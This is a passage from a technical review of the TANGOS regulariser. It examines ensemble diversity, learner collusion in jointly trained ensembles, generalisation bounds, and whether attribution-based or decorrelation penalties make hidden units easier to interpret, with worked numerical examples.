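2. If the weights sum to 1, the squared error of $f$ equals the units' weighted average error minus their diversity.
3. Units that respond to different features produce more diverse outputs.
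4. Diversity rises by more than the average error does, so the error of the whole network falls.

The second step is an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. To derive it, split each unit's error into two parts:

$$h_k - y = (h_k - f) + (f - y).$$

Squaring both sides, multiplying by $\alpha_k$ and adding up over the units gives

$$\sum_k \alpha_k (h_k - y)^2 = \sum_k \alpha_k (h_k - f)^2 + 2(f-y)\sum_k \alpha_k (h_k - f) + (f-y)^2 \sum_k \alpha_k.$$

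Because the weights sum to 1, the middle term is zero and the last term is $(f-y)^2$. Rearranging,

$$\underbrace{(f-y)^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \alpha_k (h_k - y)^2}_{\text{average unit error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \alpha_k (h_k - f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

An ordinary output layer has a bias, and its weights don't have to sum to 1, so the identity doesn't apply to it directly. Jeffares and colleagues therefore trained networks whose output weights had to sum to 1. The networks predicted the next day's peak temperature using data from 25 weather stations in South Korea.

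All the regularisers in the comparison reached a low error, but only TANGOS did so by increasing diversity, while the others lowered the average error of the individual units. The paper graphs these results, with further examples for all eight methods on the weather data and two other datasets.

These different methods gave similar results. In the main benchmark, the test error on the weather data was 0.093 for TANGOS, 0.097 for dropout and 0.099 for L2, compared with 0.118 for the unregularised network. The gap between TANGOS and L2 is smaller than the reported uncertainty for either, and batch normalisation did slightly better than both, at 0.090.

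### Diversity without any gain

The identity holds for any activations, so diversity can rise without any improvement in the prediction. Suppose two units have weights of 0.5 each and the target is 2.5:

| Outputs of the two units | Prediction | Average unit error | Diversity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 4.25 | 4 | 0.25 |
| −1 and 5 | 2 | 9.25 | 9 | 0.25 |

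A ReLU can't output −1, but it can produce the outputs in the middle row, which already quadruple the diversity. In each case the average unit error grows by exactly as much as the diversity does.

A large average error would be a warning sign in an ensemble of separately trained models, but not for hidden units, which aren't trained to predict the target individually. The loss depends only on their combined output, so a unit can be far from the target without increasing the loss, as long as others compensate.

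Diversity also depends on how a network divides each unit's contribution between its activation and its output weight. Suppose we double the activations of the unit that outputs 1, multiply those of the unit that outputs 3 by two thirds, and change the output weights to 0.25 and 0.75. The network's predictions stay the same on every input, and the attribution overlap doesn't change. But both units now output 2, so the diversity on this input falls from 1 to 0. On an input where the original outputs were 3 and 1, it rises from 1 to about 5.3.

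A more basic problem is that negative weights can make the diversity negative even when the units disagree. Jeffares and colleagues require the weights to sum to 1 but don't say they must be positive. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the units output 3 and 4, the prediction is 2 and the diversity is $2\cdot1^2 - 1\cdot2^2 = -2$. With a target of 3.5, each unit alone would be off by 0.5, but the combination would be off by 1.5. Positive weights prevent this, because the ensemble's squared error is then no higher than the weighted average of its members' squared errors.

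One fix is to include the output weight in the unit's prediction. With $m$ units, unit $k$ then predicts $m\alpha_k h_k$, and all predictions have equal weight. This version of diversity is never negative, and rescaling a unit doesn't affect it. In the example with weights 2 and −1, the units predict 12 and −8, and the diversity is 100 instead of −2, so two reasonable definitions can disagree about whether the same network is diverse.

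Lower attribution overlap also does not guarantee greater diversity. In the thermometer example, two equally weighted units that copy $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no overlap, but their average diversity is only 0.05 because the readings are similar. Units that compute $x_1$ and $x_1 + 5$ have an overlap of 1 and a diversity of 6.25. Whether TANGOS raises diversity therefore has to be tested, and the weather experiment is evidence that it can.

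### Learner collusion

Ensembles can produce a lot of diversity that doesn't help on new data. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in ensembles of whole networks. Four of the five TANGOS researchers worked on the paper.

An ensemble's networks can be trained independently, with each minimising its own loss, or jointly, with all of them minimising the loss of their combined prediction. On ImageNet, joint training gave accuracy 4 to 14 percentage points lower than independent training for all eight architectures tested, even though it directly optimises the quantity used to judge the ensemble. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

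The paper attributes this to learner collusion, in which networks shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. The units that output −1 and 5 are a simple case. Independent training would penalise both units for being far from the target, but joint training doesn't, because the extra diversity exactly offsets the extra individual error.

To look for collusion, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression datasets, including the weather data. They minimised

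$$\text{average member error} - \beta \cdot \text{diversity},$$

where $\beta = 0$ gives independent training and $\beta = 1$ gives joint training. Three results pointed to collusion:

- Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$, then shot up as $\beta$ approached 1, often far exceeding the ensemble's own squared error.
- At $\beta = 1$, typically about half of the diversity came from constant offsets. Subtracting these from the networks' outputs left the ensemble's predictions unchanged.
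- Removing a random 20% to 60% of the networks at test time raised the error much more near $\beta = 1$ than elsewhere.

In further experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training also led to a larger gap between training and test loss. But on a dataset of Facebook posts, collusion barely affected the test error, apparently because a single feature carried almost all the useful information.

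These findings weaken the ensemble explanation of TANGOS. The hidden units of a single network always train jointly, because the loss depends only on their combined output. High diversity among them could be partly artificial, so on its own it is poor evidence of better generalisation.

The comparison is limited because the ensemble members were complete networks that could each learn the task, whereas hidden units are parts of one model and share its earlier layers. The study therefore doesn't show that diversity among hidden units is harmful. TANGOS also penalises attributions, which constant offsets don't change, so it neither rewards nor prevents this simplest form of collusion.

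The offset test would also work on hidden units. When the output weights sum to 1, subtracting from each unit its average deviation from the prediction leaves the prediction unchanged. The TANGOS paper reports total diversity without this correction, so nobody knows how much of the increase on the weather data would remain after it.

### The trade-off between bias, variance and diversity

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the identity to many other loss functions. They average over the different training sets that a model might have received. A model's bias is then the error of its typical prediction, and its variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another. For an ensemble,

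$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

More diversity lowers the expected loss only if bias and variance stay the same. If two units always output −1 and 5 instead of 1 and 3, diversity rises by 8, but so does average bias, so the expected loss doesn't change. Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity should be managed rather than maximised.

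Their experiments show both possibilities. Adding more decision trees of the same depth to an ensemble left average bias and variance constant, so the whole improvement came from diversity. In ensembles of small neural networks on MNIST, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks had a lower loss because their lower bias and variance outweighed their lower diversity.

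In classification, the decomposition applies to the negative log-likelihood if the ensemble averages the members' raw class scores before converting them to probabilities. For accuracy, Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity necessarily depends on the true labels and can be negative. In a majority vote, disagreement can overturn right votes as well as correct wrong ones. The ensemble analysis in the TANGOS paper covers only squared error, although half of the paper's 20 benchmark datasets are classification tasks.

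### Why dropout seems to do opposite things

If low overlap were necessary for good generalisation, other successful regularisers should reduce it too. On the weather data, Jeffares and colleagues found that L2 and dropout increased attribution overlap in the last hidden layer, although both lowered the test error. TANGOS reduced the overlap substantially.

The TANGOS paper suggests that dropout creates redundancy because no unit can rely on particular others, which encourages several units to respond to the same features. L2 regularisation reached a specialisation penalty about as low as TANGOS did, but the units in L2-trained networks seemed to use the same weighted subset of features.

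Cogswell and colleagues trained image classifiers on different amounts of CIFAR-100 data, with and without dropout, and measured the overall size of the activation covariance matrix. Dropout reduced both the covariance and the gap between training and validation accuracy.

The two results don't conflict, because overlap compares attributions on one input and covariance compares activations across many. Consider again two features with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, and suppose that a regulariser shrinks the weights of two linear units while mixing the features slightly:

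| Weights of the two units | Attribution overlap | Activation covariance | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The overlap rises and the covariance falls, as in the two studies. The covariance falls only because the activations are smaller, even though the units have become more correlated. Cogswell and colleagues' measure also depends on scale, so smaller activations could explain some of the drop they observed.

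Genuine decorrelation can also increase overlap, as in the thermometer example. The studies also used very different data and networks, so dropout may have different effects in each.

Low overlap is not necessary for good generalisation, since L2 regularisation and dropout reduced test error while increasing overlap. It isn't sufficient either, because networks with different overlaps can make identical predictions.

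Less overfitting may cause lower covariance between units, rather than the reverse. When Cogswell and colleagues added training data, overfitting and covariance both fell, without any penalty on covariance. Their later experiments with DeCov are better evidence that lower covariance reduces overfitting, because they changed covariance deliberately, but the DeCov penalty also made it harder for the network to fit its training data.

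### Generalisation bounds with a diversity term

Some theoretical bounds on generalisation error get smaller as hidden units become less alike. *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* gives the bound most relevant to attribution overlap, based on the angles between units' weight vectors. For active units in the first hidden layer, these vectors are also the attributions.

The analysis divides the error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best network of the permitted kind, and estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a network using limited data. The main bound on estimation error assumes:

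- one hidden layer of $m$ units without biases, and a single numerical output
- limits $C_1$ on the length of the input, $C_2$ on the size of the target, $C_3$ on the length of each unit's weight vector and $C_4$ on the length of the vector of output weights
- an angle of at least $\theta$ between every pair of weight vectors, with high probability

For ReLU units, the angle enters the bound only through

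$$\sqrt{J} = C_1 C_3 C_4 \sqrt{(m-1)\cos\theta + 1},$$

which limits how large the network's output can be. With ten units, the square root is 3.2 when all the weight vectors may point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The bound therefore improves because well-separated units can't all respond strongly to the same input. This is a limit on the size of the output, and it doesn't involve units correcting one another's errors.

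The bound is also very loose. With ten ReLU units, 1,000 examples, $C_1 = C_2 = 3$, $C_3 = C_4 = 1$ and at least 95% probability that the bound holds, it limits the estimation error to about 73 for parallel weight vectors and 32 for perpendicular ones. If the target has variance 1, always predicting its average gives an error of only 1. Making the vectors perpendicular cuts the bound by more than half, but leaves it too large to be useful for estimating the error of an actual network.

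The paper's bound on approximation error, by contrast, grows with $\theta$, because forcing units apart restricts the functions they can represent. This result covers sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, and it applies only to smaller layers as the angle grows, with a maximum of 18 units at 10 degrees and six at 30 degrees. Because of this trade-off, the paper favours an intermediate level of diversity, but the bounds don't determine which angle to use in practice.

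Jin and colleagues' bound also tightens as weight correlation falls, but this result depends heavily on a questionable assumption. The bound uses the correlation between random variations of the weights around their trained values, for which they substitute the similarity of the trained weights themselves. Two units can have similar weights without their random variations being correlated.

Layer width may also be a simpler explanation for their motivating example. A network with layers of 30 units had an average weight correlation of 0.152 early in training and generalised worse than a network with layers of 110 and 10 units, where the correlation was 0.074. Random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.15 in 30 dimensions and 0.08 in 110, so width alone could account for much of the difference in correlation. Width could also affect generalisation in ways that don't involve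 correlation.

*Label-Based Diversity Measure Among Hidden Units of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts from an information-theoretic bound that depends on the data and the learning algorithm. The paper splits this bound into parts, removes those related to the weights and interprets the rest as a measure of diversity. Penalising only the remaining parts might not reduce the whole bound, because the removed parts could grow.

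None of these results covers attribution overlap in deep networks, where the attributions change from one input to another.

### Other explanations for the gains

TANGOS may help by making the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. The specialisation penalty shrinks the units' attributions directly, although larger output weights can cancel the effect. The orthogonalisation penalty can also reduce sensitivity. Suppose $m$ units each have an attribution of length 1 and an output weight of $1/m$. The output's attribution has length 1 if the units' attributions all point the same way, but only $1/\sqrt{m}$ if they are perpendicular to each other, which is about 0.32 for ten units.

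This could explain why orthogonalisation alone gave most of the improvement on several datasets in the ablation. But smoothness probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding noise to the inputs also encourages smooth predictions, and it did much worse than TANGOS in the main benchmark. A direct penalty on the output's gradient would be a better comparison, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

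TANGOS may also act as feature selection. An L1 penalty on attributions encourages units to ignore features that contribute little, which should help when many features are irrelevant. The evidence is mixed. On the soybean data, which has by far the most features, TANGOS helped, but an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights helped much more. Orthogonalisation alone often helped too, although it has no built-in preference for fewer features. Adding columns of random numbers to a dataset would test this explanation because, if it is right, the output's attributions to those columns should fall to nearly zero.

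Finally, the penalties may reduce the network's effective capacity, meaning the range of functions that training can realistically reach. This can improve generalisation whether or not units overlap. *The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2020) gives a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

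$$V\sqrt{\frac{d \log n}{n}}$$

for $d$ input features and $n$ examples, where $V$ limits the size of the permitted weights. It contains neither the number of hidden units nor any measure of their similarity. Smaller weights or fewer features are enough to lower it.

Results from other diversity penalties are consistent with a loss of capacity. On ImageNet, all three versions of Laakom and colleagues' method reduced the gap between training and test error by more than one percentage point in each of four networks. For several networks, test error fell by less than the gap did, so training error must have risen.

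Comparing networks with the same training error would help separate these effects. If TANGOS still had lower held-out error than L2 or dropout, a poorer fit to the training data couldn't explain its advantage. Measuring the size of the output's gradient in the same networks would show whether smoothness could explain it.

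## Are neurons with separate attributions easier to interpret?

Neurons with separate attributions may be easier to interpret, but the direct evidence is a set of pictures from one small network. Jeffares and colleagues showed that TANGOS gave the last ten hidden units of a digit classifier sparse attributions with little overlap. They didn't measure whether this helped anyone understand the network. Researchers have tested related training methods more thoroughly, with mixed results.

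### Four meanings of "easier to interpret"

An attribution map displays an attribution vector as a picture, with one pixel or bar for each input feature. A claim that training makes a network easier to interpret could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

| Meaning | Test | Evidence for TANGOS |
|---|---|---|
| Maps are sparser | Count the features with large attributions | Pictures, and values of the specialisation penalty |
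| A person can predict what a unit does | Show people a unit's maps, then ask them to guess its activation on new inputs | The researchers' own reading of one unit |
| Maps are faithful to the model | Change the highlighted features and see how much the output changes | None |
| Maps are stable | Retrain with new random seeds and compare | None |

Faithful attributions can still be hard to understand. A linear model with 500 nonzero weights has exactly faithful gradients, but few people could take in all 500 at once.

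A hidden unit's attributions also describe only what it responds to, not its effect on the output, so separate attributions don't guarantee separate effects. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, argue that an explanation needs both. A strongly active unit may lower the score of a class instead of raising it. To test their own explanations, they removed channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image) from a large image classifier. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen for their effect on the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the other classes largely unaffected.

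### The MNIST demonstration

Jeffares and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, one with TANGOS and one without. The last hidden layer had ten units, each connected to all ten class scores. They applied TANGOS to this layer, with weights of 100 for specialisation and 0.1 for orthogonalisation. For each image, TANGOS compared 25 of the 45 pairs of units.

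The researchers then mapped how strongly each pixel affected each unit. In the baseline network, many units responded to the same parts of the digit, while the TANGOS network's maps were sparse and overlapped little. They report the same pattern across the test images.

They examined one unit, number 5, more closely on twelve images. It appeared to detect whether the lower left of a digit contains a closed loop. Its activation was strongly positive for 0, 2, 6 and 8, strongly negative for 3, 5 and 9, where the lower curve is open, and mostly weaker for the other digits. As support, they give the weights that connect unit 5 to the ten classes:

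| Lower left of the digit | Weights from unit 5 |
|---|---|
| Closed loop | 2: 1.53, 0: 1.09, 6: 0.91, 8: 0.74 |
| Open loop | 9: −1.76, 3: −1.59, 5: −0.60 |
| Neither | 1: −0.68, 7: 0.35, 4: −0.25 |

The unit's largest weights are to classes 2, 3 and 9. Raising its activation by 1 multiplies the odds of a 2 against a 9 by $e^{1.53+1.76}$, or about 27.

The signs of all seven weights in the first two rows fit the description, but their magnitudes fit less well. The weight for 8 is half the weight for 2, although an 8 always has a closed lower loop and many people write a 2 without one. The weight for 1, which has no loop of either kind, is larger in magnitude than the weight for 5.

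The weights are also weak evidence that unit 5 detects loops. In a network that classifies well, a unit that is positive on 2s and negative on 9s will usually have weights with those signs, whatever feature triggers it. The weights therefore show that unit 5 helps to separate the two groups of digits, but it might be responding to some other difference in shape. A better test would compare 2s written with and without a loop, or erase a few pixels from the loop of a 6. If the unit detects closed loops, its activation should drop sharply when the loop is missing or broken.

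### How much do the pictures prove?

The demonstration uses one dataset and one training run of each network, and examines one unit in detail. It includes no human study and no numerical score for sparsity or overlap, and the paper doesn't report either network's accuracy.

The penalties also directly optimise for sparse maps with little overlap. Such maps are therefore evidence that the optimisation worked, but they don't show that the units are easier to understand. Even the sparsity is hard to judge by eye, because all ten maps share one colour scale, and a unit with weak attributions would look almost blank even if they were spread over many pixels. Dividing each map's L1 norm by its L2 norm would give a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on the overall strength of the attributions.

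The network's design makes separation easier than usual, too. The ten-unit layer has no ReLU, so the class scores are $Wh + c$, where $h$ lists the ten activations. For any invertible $10 \times 10$ matrix $A$,

$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah).$$

The network can therefore replace its ten units with ten mixtures of them and keep every prediction the same. The attributions mix in the same way, so some of these equivalent sets of units have much tidier maps than others. TANGOS can favour a tidy set without changing what the network has learned. The tidier maps are easier to read, but unit 5 belongs to only one of many possible ways to divide up the same classifier. A ReLU would rule out most of these mixtures, so the result may not carry over to the ReLU layers in the tabular experiments.

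Jeffares and colleagues list better interpretability as future work, which is fair given the evidence. They published the notebook for this demonstration, so it would be easy to repeat with more seeds and proper scores.

### Sparse gradients in tabular and medical data

In *The Neural LASSO*, Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017) used a method that resembles the specialisation penalty but shrinks the gradients of the network's output (the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes) instead of those of hidden units. They measured sparsity directly by counting, for each example, the features whose gradient was at least a tenth as large as the largest one. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change this count, which therefore avoids the scale problem of the L1 norm.

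The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for three versions of a fully connected network, with the average number of features in brackets:

| Dataset | Features | No L1 penalty | L1 on weights | L1 on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 49 | 0.943 (8) | 0.961 (5) | **0.994** (2) |
| Census income | 89 | 0.905 (35) | **0.910** (15) | **0.910** (9) |
| Deaths from sepsis | 47 | 0.708 (35) | 0.816 (27) | **0.827** (20) |
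| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | **0.900** (4,167) | 0.862 (269) | 0.820 (35) |

In the synthetic data, the label depends on only two features at a time, and which two varies by region of the input space. The gradient penalty reduced the number of features in the explanations to exactly two and also gave the best predictions. On the newsgroup posts, it gave the sparsest explanations but the worst predictions, probably because many words each carry a little information. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the number of features only from 1,472 to 1,432, and accuracy dropped by 1.6 points.

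The sepsis data come from intensive-care patients. With the gradient penalty, the link between a laboratory value and the predicted risk of death often changed smoothly as the value moved outside its normal range. With an L1 penalty on the weights, the link generally kept the same sign at every value, even where this made no clinical sense. Ross and colleagues judged this from plots and didn't test whether clinicians could use the explanations.

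These results support sparser explanations of a model's output, but they don't show that hidden units become distinct. On the sepsis data, the gradient penalty made the hidden units ignore the same features. That simplifies the output's attributions even if all the units respond to the same remaining features.

### Saliency-guided training

A saliency map is an attribution map for the model's output. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, tried to make such maps more faithful by changing how the network trains. For images, each training step does the following:

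1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel.
2. Replace the pixels that have the smallest gradients with random values.
3. Penalise any difference between the predictions for the original and the altered image.

This teaches the network to ignore features that it already treats as unimportant. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 3.3 times as long.

To test faithfulness on MNIST, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell faster after saliency-guided training than after ordinary training, whichever attribution method ranked the pixels. They interpret this as evidence of better explanations, but it could also mean that the network relies on fewer pixels. For example, suppose one model averages ten copies of a reading and another uses only the first copy. Both have exactly faithful gradients, but deleting the top-ranked feature removes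 a tenth of the first model's signal and all of the second's.

Their synthetic time series give a stronger test because the informative features are known in advance. They measured how much more precisely each attribution method found these features than a random ranking did. In a convolutional network, saliency-guided training raised this advantage from 0.233 to 0.291 for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input. In a transformer, it fell from 0.061 to 0.044, and precision got worse for five of the six attribution methods.

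The text results were also uneven. On film reviews, removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.240, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the highlighted words preserved the prediction slightly less well than keeping random words, lowering the probability by 0.387 compared with 0.366.

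### Clean maps can be unfaithful

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a saliency map can look convincing while hardly depending on the model. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If the maps barely change, they can't explain what the original network learned.

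Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through each ReLU and gives crisper maps, but these resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input, which is especially misleading on MNIST. The background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore stays visible even when the network has learned random labels.

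The TANGOS pictures use plain gradients, so they avoid both of these problems. But Adebayo and colleagues tested ordinary networks, whose training didn't reward tidy maps. The TANGOS penalties ignore the labels, so they might produce sparse, separate maps even in a network trained on shuffled labels. Training such a network would be a useful control. If its maps looked just as tidy, tidiness would be no evidence that the units had learned anything about digits.

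Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question how much the tests prove. They point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network's map may rightly highlight it. They therefore built tasks where they knew which object the map should highlight. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and both gave different maps for an untrained network. They conclude that such tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

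*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) agrees that neither a pass nor a failure settles whether a method is valid on every task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the original tests to models that locate objects in images. The images with two objects would also suit TANGOS, because one network could learn to identify both the digit and the shape, and researchers could check whether different units respond to each.

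Tests that remove or replace features also have problems. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, found that four common tests ranked attribution methods differently. One reason is that altered images may look unlike anything the network saw in training, which can lower accuracy by itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that results also depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

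Training on attributions depends on those attributions being faithful, as *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) notes. For example, a unit's output could be flat at every training example and rise steeply between them, in which case TANGOS would record almost no attribution for a feature that matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats training on attributions as a supplement to faithfulness tests on the finished model, which are still necessary.

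### Sparsity, stability and trust

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured several of these properties in the same networks. They studied adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to increase the loss as much as possible. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal attributions and approaches 1 when a few pixels dominate.

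On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74, but their faithfulness score fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21. On CIFAR-10, the faithfulness score rose from 0.20 to 0.23. The maps became more stable to noise added to the images but less stable relative to changes in the class scores, so an explanation could change noticeably while the prediction barely changed. Smoothing the activations in an early layer restored some of the lost stability.

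Stability can also be trivial, since an attribution map that never changes is perfectly stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* describes a model whose attributions became most robust only after its accuracy had fallen to chance. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), some of the less robust attribution methods scored higher on faithfulness.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from the two datasets. On a five-point scale, average trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, even though the latter were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Because ratings like these measure how convincing a map is, a prediction task would be a better test of whether people understand the model.

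### A penalty that made units less specialised

Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, measured specialisation separately from the penalty meant to encourage it. Each hidden unit in their small networks responds most strongly near one point on a line, called its prototype. The overlap penalty uses activations rather than attributions. It multiplies the activations of two units on the same training input and adds up the products.

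Units can satisfy this penalty by moving their prototypes so far from the data that they hardly respond to it. In networks with at least 30 units, every prototype moved away like this. Specialisation here is the number of different units that are closest to at least one training point, divided by the number of points. With 100 units and 100 points, it fell to about 0.01, so one unit was closest to every point.

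They emphasise that the penalised networks fitted the data as well as the others did. That comparison is weak because neither group fitted the data well. The targets were random numbers between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.083. With 100 points, both groups had errors of 0.087 to 0.090.

Inactive units can lower the measured overlap in TANGOS, so a study of interpretability would need to report how often each unit is active. It would also need to check many inputs, since a unit with a sparse attribution map on each input may still respond to unrelated things on different inputs.

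### Correlated inputs

When two features carry nearly the same information, separate attributions can give a false impression of separate roles. Suppose two equally accurate thermometers measure the same air, and two hidden units both respond to temperature but turn on at different thresholds. Here are three ways to connect them, with attributions on a day when both units are on:

| First unit | Second unit | Attribution overlap | Average L1 norm |
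|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

The specialisation penalty is the same in all three arrangements. The orthogonalisation penalty is lower in the first two, where each unit appears to specialise in its own thermometer, although both units respond to temperature. The third arrangement may even predict better, because averaging two readings with independent errors halves the variance of the error.

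Both arrangements incur the same penalties, because swapping the two features leaves every L1 norm and cosine unchanged. The expected prediction error is also the same if the thermometers are equally good. The starting weights and the order of the training examples therefore decide which unit gets which thermometer. If the first unit is described as "the detector for thermometer 1", it may respond to thermometer 2 instead after retraining.

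*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies the same problem for explanations of a model's output. Its central result is that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are collinear, meaning strongly linearly related. One experiment compared rankings of features by their contributions to the predictions across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs and close to random for the worst pair. On synthetic data, averaging the attributions of about 25 models removed most of the variation.

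Averaging is harder for hidden units, because unit 5 in one network has no fixed counterpart in the next. Researchers would first have to match the units, for example by choosing the pairing that maximises the total cosine similarity between their attributions. They could then check whether matched units are more similar than randomly paired ones. Coarser comparisons may also help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) retrained image classifiers with different seeds and found that its main measures, which compare attributions by image region, were highly stable.

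For tabular data, researchers could group strongly correlated features and add up the attributions within each group before comparing units. For the two thermometers, the sum is 1 for both units in every row of the table. This shows that both units depend on temperature, and the sums stay the same if retraining swaps the thermometers.

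## Does decorrelating activations give each neuron a single meaning?

Decorrelating activations doesn't, by itself, give each neuron a single meaning. Covariance only measures how units vary together, so two uncorrelated units can each still respond to several unrelated things. Methods that make activations or weights sparse have come closer to single meanings, but they either need a second network to interpret the first or require far more compute for training.

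A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and a monosemantic unit responds to just one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known example from 2017, a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Researchers usually call the things a unit responds to "features", meaning recognisable properties such as a curve or a dog's snout. Because "feature" can also mean a raw input such as a pixel, "concept" is a clearer term.

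### Three concepts in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how polysemantic units arise by training small networks on artificial data. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, which give the strengths of $n$ concepts. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden activations and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

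Each concept is absent (zero) with some fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores concept $i$.

When the concepts were usually present, the network stored only the $m$ most important ones, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored more than $m$ concepts by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This overlap causes interference, because one concept partly activates the directions of others. But rare concepts seldom occur together, and the ReLU can remove small errors, so storing the extra concepts is worth the interference.

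For three equally rare and equally important concepts in two units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

| Concept present (strength 1) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the concepts vary independently with variance $v$, the covariance between the units is

$$v\,\bigl(1\cdot 0 + (-0.5)(0.87) + (-0.5)(-0.87)\bigr) = 0.$$

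The DeCov penalty would be zero here, yet unit 1 responds to all three concepts and unit 2 responds to two. The units' attributions to the three inputs are perpendicular, so the orthogonalisation penalty in TANGOS would be zero too.

The arrangement works well as long as concepts appear one at a time. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. If the first two concepts are both present at full strength, the network recovers only half of each. But if each concept independently appears in 5% of inputs, only 0.7% of inputs contain two or more.

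These hidden units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. The same problem can arise more simply in a ReLU layer. With four independent concepts, one unit could add up the first two and another unit the last two. The units would have no covariance and no attribution overlap, but each would still respond to two unrelated concepts. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a ReLU, many units came to represent a single concept, but they became polysemantic as the concepts became rarer.

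### Rotation preserves decorrelation

A more general argument shows why zero covariance can't identify interpretable units. Whitened activations are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix $I$. If $Q$ is any rotation matrix, the covariance matrix of the rotated activations $Qh$ is

$$Q\,I\,Q^\top = I.$$

Rotating a set of uncorrelated units with equal variance gives another set of uncorrelated units, usually with different meanings. Suppose two units respond to independent concepts $a$ and $b$, each with variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives units that compute $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Both units now mix the two concepts, but their covariance is still zero.

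If the layer has no ReLU, the next layer can undo the rotation, as in the MNIST demonstration. A ReLU greatly limits which rotations the next layer can undo. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with a ReLU has a privileged basis, meaning that the units' directions are special. They stress that this makes it sensible to ask what a unit means but doesn't guarantee that concepts will line up with units.

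DeCov doesn't require equal variances, so it penalises some rotations. If $a$ has variance 4 and $b$ has variance 1, the 45-degree rotation creates a covariance of 1.5. But the network can rescale its units to equal variance before rotating them, and the next layer can reverse both steps.

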